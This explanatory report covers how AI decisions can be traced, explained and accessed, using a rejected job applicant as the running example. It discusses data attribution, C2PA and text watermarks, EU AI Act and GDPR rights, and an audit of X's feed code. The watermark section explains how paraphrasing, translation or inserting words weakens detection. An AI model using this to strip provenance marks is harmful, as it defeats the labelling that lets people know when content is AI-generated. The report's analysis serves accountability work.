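Deleting every training sentence that states a fact might not change a model's answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. They gave both models multiple-choice questions. Their figures imply that the first model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right and the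 second still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some unusual ways of naming people and places, and a model can sometimes guess from general associations. Still, the result suggests that models can get many facts right without training on a sentence that states them.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true. If the screening tool wrote that the applicant "lacks relevant experience", a search might find the phrase in hundreds of recruitment guides. Those guides could explain the wording, but not why the model applied it to her. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning, so it has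 less text to match, and the same is true of a hiring score.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are meant to answer the causal question: how would the output change if a particular training example were removed or given more weight? The sure way to find out is to train the model again without the example, but doing this for every example would take billions of training runs. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger and colleagues give the formula as

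*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*θ\**, *z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*θ\**, *z*)

- *z* is the training example, and *z′* is the output under investigation.
- *θ\** stands for the trained model's weights.
- *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model considers a text improbable.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
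- ᵀ means that one multiplies the gradient for *z′* by the rest of the formula, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for *z* gives the direction in which that example pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian uses this to estimate how far the weights would move without the example, given all the other training data. The gradient for *z′* then converts that movement into a change in the output's loss. If the score is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported the output.

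A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is far too large to invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid inverting the full Hessian. GradSim ignores the Hessian and measures only how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it using smaller tables for each layer.

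The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the weights would increase the loss. Developers rarely train networks that far, and the usual mathematical corrections change what the score measures.

### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers test data attribution methods in two main ways, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They retrain models on random subsets of the training data and check whether the method predicted the results, or they check whether the method ranks known supporting examples first.

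The best results come from the retraining test. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) work backwards through every step of the training run to calculate the exact effect of a very small change in an example's weight, which avoids approximating the Hessian. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, many times, leaving out a different random 1% of the examples each time. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed more data.

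MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run for each output it investigates, so nobody could use it on every rejected applicant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the scores for many outputs at once. The language-model experiments in *MAGIC* covered only fine-tuning, not the much larger first stage of training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that an exact score describes only one training run, so a second run on the same data in a different order might rank the examples differently. This would matter less to the applicant, who wants to know about the particular model that scored her.

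Results on the ranking test are weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens and examined the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential. In the test of one grammatical construction, up to 86% of those sentences contained the construction. In the tests of facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact, and only 26% did when the model had trained on Wikipedia. Most of the other sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned just one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

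It is hard to say how many of these were mistakes. If a model can learn about Paris from sentences that never mention France, some of these may have influenced the answer. The models were also small, and each was trained only once.

In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. They then removed the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each altered name and retrained the model. It repeated the false facts less often than when simpler search methods had chosen the examples. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. For now, the attribution methods that need less computation are better suited to choosing examples for a retraining experiment than to deciding whose data caused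 an output. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on them could lead to unfair payments to rights holders or unwarranted blame.

### Signed metadata

An output is much easier to trace to the system that made it if the system labels it. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how to attach a signed record to a file. An image generator might record that AI made the picture, add a hash of the picture and sign the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has since altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

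A valid signature shows who vouched for the record, but not that the record is true. A more common problem is that the record disappears. Copying, reformatting or re-uploading content can remove its metadata, according to an article on Mondaq. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a signed record of each change, but other software may delete the whole history, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the picture.

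Plain text cannot carry such a record. If the employer sent the rejection as a PDF, the file could carry one, but pasting the text into an email or a translation program would leave it behind.

### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known scheme for text in 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

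Let *T* be the number of tokens in a text, *g* the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step and *s* the number of green tokens found. Text without the watermark should contain about *gT* green tokens. The test measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*s* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green each time and the detector counts 140 green tokens. Then

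*z* = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Text without the watermark would score this high only about once in 100 million times. Short texts are hard to test because a 50-token text with the same share of green tokens would score only 2.8, which happens by chance once in a few hundred texts.

Editing weakens the pattern gradually. If somebody rewrote half of the 200 tokens, about half of the new ones would be green by chance. The count would fall to around 120 and *z* to 2.8. An 800-token text edited in the same way would still score 5.7. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which tested a similar detector, also found that paraphrasing a text or translating it into Chinese and back made the watermark harder to detect, and that the signal was stronger in longer texts. Translating a text and leaving it in the other language replaces every token, which should remove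 this kind of watermark completely.

Some watermarks carry a short message, which could name the model or the customer. The one in *Look It Up* (2026) held up fairly well when an attacker deleted or lightly paraphrased 10% of the tokens. Inserting words did more damage because it made the detector read the wrong message more often. A wrong message could be worse for traceability than no message, since it might point to the wrong system.

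### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a mark without a means of detecting it is not enough. As far as technically feasible, the methods must be effective, reliable, robust against alterations and attacks, and interoperable with other providers' methods. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

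The duty covers only whether AI made the content, and many investigators would want to know more. Under the guidelines, providers do not have to keep a full history of the content, and marking it should not involve processing information about who created it.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that no single technique can yet meet all four requirements. The code therefore asks for at least two kinds of marking in most cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes these as signed, time-stamped metadata, where the format allows it, and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry the metadata, and texts under 200 tokens do not need the watermark. The news industry standards body IPTC (2026) says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's metadata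 criteria.

Detection is less settled. Signatories must generally offer a free way to check content, but people may have to try each provider's detector in turn. IPTC reports that the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a shared solution, such as a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the code keeps tools that try to recognise AI content without relying on a mark optional, on the grounds that they are not mature enough. No common benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first test their marks by their own methods.

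The European Commission (2026) has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. It says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Content generated before August does not need a mark.

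The exceptions leave a gap for translated text. The guidelines classify AI translation as standard editing, which needs no mark. If somebody generates an article with one system and translates it with another, the translation may destroy the first system's watermark, and the second system is not required to add its own.

The applicant's score of 61 is also outside the duty, because the guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers. The tool's written reasons probably need a mark, because the exemption for internal business systems covers only output that is "strictly technical in nature", and an assessment of a person does not seem to fit that description. The tool's maker may rely on the model provider's watermark but remains responsible for complying. If the reasons are shorter than 200 tokens, the code does not require a watermark.

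## User access to explanations, records, code and weights

If the applicant found a watermark in the written reasons for her rejection, she would learn that AI wrote them, but not what her score was or how to challenge it. "Access" can mean anything from being allowed to use a product to having the model's weights, so a company can truthfully claim to offer it while withholding what a particular person needs. The table lists eight kinds of access, roughly in order of how much of the system each makes available.

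| Kind of access | What it enables | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Using the system | Getting outputs and learning its habits | Everything behind the screen, including which version is running |
| Being told it is an AI | Deciding how far to rely on it, or asking for a person | What it does with the information |
| Seeing one's own data and records | Finding errors, such as a garbled file | How the data led to the result, and how other people fared |
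| Receiving an explanation | Judging whether the result is worth challenging | Whether the explanation matches the computation |
| Contesting a result | Having a person reconsider it | Whether the same error affected others |
| Testing freely | Finding out which changes alter the output | Why they do, and whether the version tested made the original decision |
| Reading the code | Checking the written rules and finding bugs | Learned behaviour, and whether this is the code in use |
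| Holding the weights and training data | Rerunning, studying and retraining the model | What the deployer did with its outputs |

People can have a more advanced level of access without having the more basic ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a job applicant may be unable to find out what score a tool built on that model gave her. She also cannot use the tool, because only the recruiter has an account. Seeing records and contesting results mostly help people with their own cases, while code and weights mostly help experts answer questions about the whole system.

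The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is narrow. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a law firm's summary of the current rules, the European Commission's guidelines exclude from this duty customer service staff who use AI assistance and AI responses that another person passes on. If a recruiter pasted a model's reasons into an email to an applicant, Article 50(1) would not require anyone to mention the model.

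### A person's own data

The applicant's strongest rights today come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under Article 15, people can ask a controller whether it holds personal data about them and request a copy. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the example, this is the employer, which normally has a month to answer.

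This right also covers data that an organisation has produced about someone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that a woman could use the right to obtain the credit profile that had counted against her. By the same reasoning, the applicant could ask for her score of 61 and the text that the tool extracted from her file. Comparing that text with her own copy would take no technical skill and would reveal whether the software had lost a page of her work history.

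Her right to a copy does not cover other candidates' scores or the tool's instructions, and she cannot get a copy of a record the employer never kept.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people who ask about automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences for them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely settled the question in February 2025.

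The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet led it to conclude that she was not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company argued that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, even though the company had supplied nothing further.

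CK challenged that refusal, and the court hearing her challenge appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court had reason to be suspicious, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

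The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

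They based this on the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for a decision.

The judges ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. They also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

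The judgment prevents a company from avoiding an explanation by claiming secrecy or supplying only equations. However, the judges did not give CK a general right to the comparison data that the expert had recommended, so she would have to rely on an authority or a court to check the explanation.

### What the employer would have to explain

A meaningful explanation of the applicant's rejection would have to cover the ranking as well as her score, because she might have been interviewed with a score of 61 if the other applicants had been weaker.

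To tell the applicant whether her career break mattered, the employer could have the tool's maker remove the break from her application and rescore it enough times to average out chance. Suppose the twentieth and last candidate invited scored 66. If the original application averaged 61 over fifty runs and the edited one averaged 68, the break probably kept her from getting an interview. The reasons the tool generated with her score would be a poor substitute for this test, because they may not describe the "procedure and principles actually applied".

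An explanation of an AI system's decision can still mislead if its limits aren't stated. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short statement to each explanation, saying which conclusions a reader may draw from it. In the paper's loan example, changing one detail might reverse a refusal, but only if the applicant's other details stay within a very small range. Similarly, a job applicant might learn that another year's experience would have got her an interview, then reapply a year later with a new job title and be rejected again.

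The applicant has a good argument that the employer owes her an explanation of the logic. The employer might object that Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and here a recruiter pressed the button. But nobody read the applications below twentieth place, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice also held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The applicant's argument would be much weaker if the recruiter had read every application and used the score as one consideration among several.

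### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that does not depend on full automation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out its conditions:

- The deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
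- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no valid exception applies.

Someone who meets these conditions can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Recruitment tools are on the Annex III list, and a rejection based partly on a score is still based on the system's output. Article 86 could therefore help the applicant if a recruiter's involvement took her case outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

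A provider can claim that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Providers make this assessment themselves, as Kowalski notes. This argument would probably fail for the maker of the screening tool, because the Act does not exempt systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling.

Article 86 may entitle the applicant to less than the GDPR does. An employer might say only that the tool's "role" was to rank applications and that the "main elements" of the decision were her score and the cut-off. The European consumer organisation BEUC reads the provision more generously in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people must learn which specific data the system used and how it reached the outcome, so that they can recognise a violation of their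 rights. Such an explanation would be more useful to the applicant, but it goes well beyond the article's wording.

It is also unclear when the right starts. Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), written before this year's amendments, gives that date for Article 86. The postponement of the high-risk rules covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rule that makes a recruitment tool high-risk is in the postponed part, and an employer could argue that there are no high-risk tools to explain until that part applies.

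Waiting until December 2027 might not help the applicant either. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the exemption for older systems applies to the whole AI Act. If that interpretation is right, an employer that kept the same tool could refuse for years to give the explanation described in Article 86.

### Contesting and testing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's argument that an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the recipient cannot use it to contest, correct or object to something. Article 86 provides only the explanation. If the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply and the employer relies on consent or the needs of a contract, the applicant can also give her side, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. But none of this guarantees her an interview, because a reviewer may look at the same ranking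 and reach the same conclusion.

If an applicant suspects discrimination, an equality body may be able to see documentation that she cannot. The amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, and that authority can demand it from the provider or deployer. The equality body could then use the documentation to decide whether to pursue her case.

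A job applicant would find testing the tool freely more convincing than any explanation from the employer. She could submit fifty versions of her application and see what changed the score. But she could also keep adjusting her wording until the score rose, which gives the tool's maker a fair reason to refuse her this access. An appeals assessor could run the same tests, if the tool allowed it, without giving candidates a way to manipulate their scores.

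### What X's published code reveals

Anyone can read published source code without a legal claim or the company's cooperation. In 2023, the social network X (formerly Twitter) published much of the code for its recommender system, which chooses the posts in each user's feed, and it released a major update in 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 that readers of the code would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines whether they can.

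Audits of this kind are rare. A review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code, and it concerned news apps. X's release contains about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer traced the code backwards from the finished feed:

1. They used X's public statements to list the components that it described as live or recently changed.
2. They started with the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each of those components.
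3. They set aside any component that the current feed could not reach.
4. They followed every signal that a component used back to its source, until it ended inside the release or left it.
5. They classified each component and recorded every missing dependency as a "dead end".

They used four classes of inspectability:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | A filter that removes posts older than 48 hours |
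| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | The request to an outside service or model | The model that predicts how a viewer will react to a post |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the selection |

The difference between these classes is clearest in the ranking. The system gathers about 1,700 posts for a feed, and a model called Navi predicts how the viewer will respond to each, such as the probability of a like or a reply. In simplified form, if *p₁, p₂, …* are these probabilities and *w₁, w₂, …* are the weights that X gives them, a post's score is

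score = (*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + …) × adjustment factors

The release does not include Navi, so the probabilities are in Class III. The weights are in Class II, because all 30 are set to zero by default and X keeps the real values elsewhere. With the published values, the sum in brackets would be zero for every post. The adjustment factors have usable defaults, although X can override them. These defaults would multiply the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75 twice, leaving about 56% of it.

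The code also shows part of the filtering, including the 48-hour limit and four filters that remove posts labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The labels come from Grok, X's language model, but the release contains neither the model nor the prompts used to produce them, so readers cannot find out what Grok labels as spam. They also cannot tell whether the filters are running, because the filters are off by default.

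Bekavac and Mayer write in their summary that the components deciding how posts are filtered and ranked are in the two least inspectable classes, III and IV. In their tables, the ranking models and Grok's labels are in those classes, but the weights are in Class II and the age limit is in Class I. The release contains many of the rules for using predictions and labels, but little about how the models produce them.

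They found 13 dead ends on the path to the live feed, three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. The missing items include both ranking models, Grok's prompts and label definitions, the real weight values, and the criteria for evergreen content. The on/off switches for several components are also missing, so readers cannot tell which parts of the published system are active.

Published code can also mislead readers when parts of it are out of date. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other viewers. The 2025 feed no longer applies these boosts, which are either gone or remain in code that the feed cannot reach. The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but its effect is unknown. The researchers also counted 36 references in the unreachable code to settings that no longer exist. They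 would have mistaken these for dead ends if they had not checked which code the feed could reach.

The release did let them examine some of X's claims. Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. The released ranking code does not use the label, which supports the comment. However, the code can log how many posts of each kind a particular viewer received. Outsiders cannot tell whether this logging is switched on, or whether unreleased services use the results.

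Bekavac and Mayer could not confirm that X runs the code it published. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository they studied has had only two substantive updates since its first release. They did not analyse the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026, so their results apply to the 2025 release.

Publishing more code would not close all of these gaps. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor would need X's stored record of the label it used for a post, because running the model again might produce a different one.

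The screening tool would raise the same difficulty. If its maker published the source code, an expert might find a bug in how the tool reads uploaded files, but the scoring would appear only as a request to another company's model. The scoring is the most important step, and it would fall in Class III of Bekavac and Mayer's scheme.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

X chose what to publish, but European law can require large platforms to disclose more to researchers. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires them to describe the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language, and Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can request non-public data to study systemic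 risks, such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections.

The Act does not mention source code as something researchers can request, but does not exclude it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest turning the points where their analysis could go no further into a list of precise requests. A researcher could ask, for example, for the real ranking weights, or for the scores of matched posts with and without the author's checkmark. Both are much more specific than asking X to explain its algorithm.

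A platform may withhold data even when someone has a right to it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including one concerning researchers' access to data. A job applicant scored by a tool sold to employers could not use Article 40(4) of the Act, which is for vetted researchers studying very large platforms.

### Open weights and the missing data

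If the screening tool used a model with open weights, the tool's maker could download the model instead of sending requests to another company. The maker would then have a fixed version that no provider could change, and could store a hash of the weights with the applicant's score. An assessor could later load the same weights, prompt and settings and score the application again.

The maker could also test the model locally as often as it liked, without sending real applications to an outside company. Researchers could record the activity of the model's units while it processed an application with a career break, or alter that activity and see how the score changed. An API that returns only text doesn't allow local testing or access to the model's internals.

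Open-weight models are now widely used. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Running one is still expensive. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leading model on a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In its survey with the research firm SlashData, developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing more often than any other difficulty. An employer that rents an open model from a host avoids that cost, but again has to trust the host to serve the version it advertises.

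Weights also do not show how a model came to behave as it does. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to publish data they cannot legally share, but they must describe all of the data in detail. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the definition requires.

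Mozilla does not make this requirement easy to see, because the ten points it prints beside the finding come from the OSI's older definition for software and don't mention data. The finding makes sense only under the OSI's definition for AI.

The sixteen releases do not represent every open model. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, and OLMo's training data are public too. Full release is therefore possible, but the developers of the most prominent open models have not chosen it. With the weights alone, an expert could measure whether the screening model penalises career breaks. The expert would also need the data to investigate whether any penalty came from old hiring advice, and would have to retrain the model to test that theory properly.

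Even a complete release would not give the applicant her own records, because the weights do not contain the employer's cut-off or the text the tool extracted from her file.

### What chat users can see

People who use a chatbot directly have more access than the applicant does. They see every answer and can repeat a question in different words, and some providers also publish the system prompt, which contains the chatbot's standing instructions. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024. xAI did the same for Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt led it to post about South African politics in unrelated conversations. A reader can check a published prompt for political instructions or limits on what the chatbot may discuss, but has to trust that the provider is using that version. Anthropic's published prompts also apply only to its own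 apps, not to a screening tool that uses Claude through the API.

Many chatbots also display some of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid these steps and showed users a summary written by a model, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Google and Anthropic also adopted summaries in 2025, whereas DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the full text. A summary can help a user notice that the model has misread a question, but it may leave out the step where the mistake occurred. The full text would reveal more, but even the full text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

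Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can download their conversation histories, and in the EU the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data in any case. An exported history is useful evidence in a dispute because it preserves the user's words and the model's replies even if the user later loses access to the account. It is much less useful for learning why the model gave a particular answer. Schmalbach found no platform that supplies a full record of how a response was produced, so a user may have the whole conversation and still not know which models, filters and settings were used.

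## How transparency, traceability and access depend on one another

A user who gets a full chat history with no record of the models and settings behind it has access without traceability. Official texts on AI often treat transparency, traceability or access as part of one of the others, but they differ on which includes which.

### Where official texts put traceability

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act makes traceability part of transparency by defining transparent systems as those developed and used in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". Under the same definition, people should also know when they are dealing with an AI, deployers should know the system's capabilities and limitations, and affected persons should know their rights. The wording draws on 2019 guidelines from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. According to a summary by PANELFIT, an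 EU-funded project, the guidelines divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Developers should document datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can find out why a decision was wrong. Explanations should suit the person asking, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

This arrangement implies that the records are partly for outsiders, so the rejected applicant could argue that the employer keeps its logs partly so that it can answer her. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law, and the Act's binding articles are narrower. For example, providers must give instructions for use to deployers, and each company keeps its own logs. Accountability is also the only one of the recital's seven principles that it doesn't define.

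The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts traceability under accountability, in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, and has a separate principle for transparency. Under Principle 1.5, organisations should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. This suggests that these organisations hold the records and consult them when somebody asks. The person asking might get an answer based on the records without seeing them.

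The US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in 2020, including one that its AI should be "traceable", which covers transparency. According to the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, "relevant personnel", meaning its own staff, should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An employer could follow this principle by teaching its recruiters how its screening tool works, without telling applicants anything about it.

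Azarang quotes another arrangement, from the US standards agency NIST, which combines "Accountability and Traceability" in one security principle. Under this principle, an action in a computer system should be traceable to the entity on whose behalf the system took it. A record that meets this requirement identifies a responsible party but need not explain the action.

Some of these differences reflect the purpose of each text. The Defense Department was setting rules for its own systems, so it naturally had its own staff in mind. But a company that calls its product "traceable" could mean any of these things, and a buyer would have to ask who can read the records.

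### Four systems that meet one demand and fail another

Suppose the screening tool's maker keeps complete logs but doesn't share them, so only the maker can trace a decision. The log records that the tool lost a page of the applicant's work history, but neither she nor the employer can find this out. Because of the error, she doesn't get an interview and the employer may miss a good candidate.

A system can also have good documentation and poor traceability. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text on data protection, describes a hypothetical hospital whose documents for a diagnosis tool omit a change of model. If the documents are otherwise excellent and available to everyone, readers can learn how the hospital tested a model, but no record shows which version made a particular diagnosis. A data protection authority that relies on the documents might order safeguards suited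 to the old model. The hospital would then pay for useless measures, and its patients would remain exposed to the new model's faults.

In another case, a developer lets anyone download a model's weights but gives no account of the training data. Experts can study the model freely, but a novelist who suspects that the developer trained it on her books has no record to consult.

Finally, suppose an employer tells the applicant, accurately and in plain language, that it denied her an interview because of her career break. It has the records to prove this, but it accepts no appeals, and the law in her country doesn't require it to. She has an answer and a complete trace, but lacks the part of user access that would let her contest the result. Later applicants with career breaks will suffer too, because nobody can make the employer reconsider.

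### Why each demand relies on the others

These cases show that an organisation can meet each demand separately, but there are good reasons to think that each loses much of its value without the others.

An outsider can properly check a disclosure only if it refers to an identifiable system. According to the summary of Joshua Kroll's talk *Accountable Algorithms*, an authority that wants to enforce a policy has little assurance that the rules a company presents are the ones it applied to real people. Published safety evaluations have the same weakness when they do not identify the version that customers receive.

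An assessor can test some claims, such as a claim that career breaks do not affect scores, on a live system without any records. But if the assessor found a penalty for career breaks, the maker could reply that the fault appeared only after the applicant was rejected, and nobody could refute this without a record of the system's versions.

A trace helps an outsider only if they, or someone acting for them, can read it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". The reader must also be able to follow the trace from one company to the next. Singh, Cobbe and Norval, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, argue in their work on "decision provenance" that accountability requires exposing how data flows between organisations as well as inspecting models.

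Sealed logs may help people who never see them. Engineers may take more care when software records what they do, though they have less reason to if they know that nobody will ever look at the records. The maker may also use the logs to find and fix a bug, which would help future applicants but would not get this applicant her interview.

Access also depends on the information existing. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that an organisation cannot disclose information it does not have. A court could order the employer to hand over its reasons for inviting only 20 candidates and get nothing if nobody had written them down. Free testing is a partial exception because it creates new information. An expert with access to the tool could measure the effect of a career break even if the maker had never done so.

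Someone who wants to hold an organisation to account will therefore usually need all three, but the records have to come first, because an authority can open a sealed log years later but can't recover a record that nobody kept. *Outlining Traceability* also makes traceability central and uses it to work out how, when and why transparency can serve accountability.

### Conflicts with privacy, secrecy and security

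Records detailed enough to trace a decision usually contain a lot of personal data. To check whether the tool treated the applicant like everyone else, an assessor would also need the other 179 applications. Organisations commonly compromise by limiting how long they keep such records and who can see them, and by replacing names with codes. The codes give only partial protection, because a detailed work history often identifies someone even when their name has been removed.

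Testing for discrimination makes the conflict worse because it can require data on ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law protects especially strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the reasons for the July amendments, the amended Act extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The employer could therefore check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, but only if using the data is strictly necessary and the same safeguards are in place.

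Trade secrecy is hard to reconcile with disclosure. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) explains that AI companies rely on it largely because their systems often do not qualify for patents or copyright. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can last indefinitely. It stops competitors from copying a company's work, but it can also conceal unrepresentative data or careless programming, and it makes even a simple decision tree opaque to people who are not allowed to see it.

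The usual compromise is for companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities that must keep them confidential. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits laws that require this in the public interest, and Söderlund argues that the AI Act is such a law. She also suggests that trade secrecy would no longer apply to the extent that companies follow the Act's technical standards. This seems doubtful, because a published standard shows what kinds of facts companies must record, but not what any particular company wrote.

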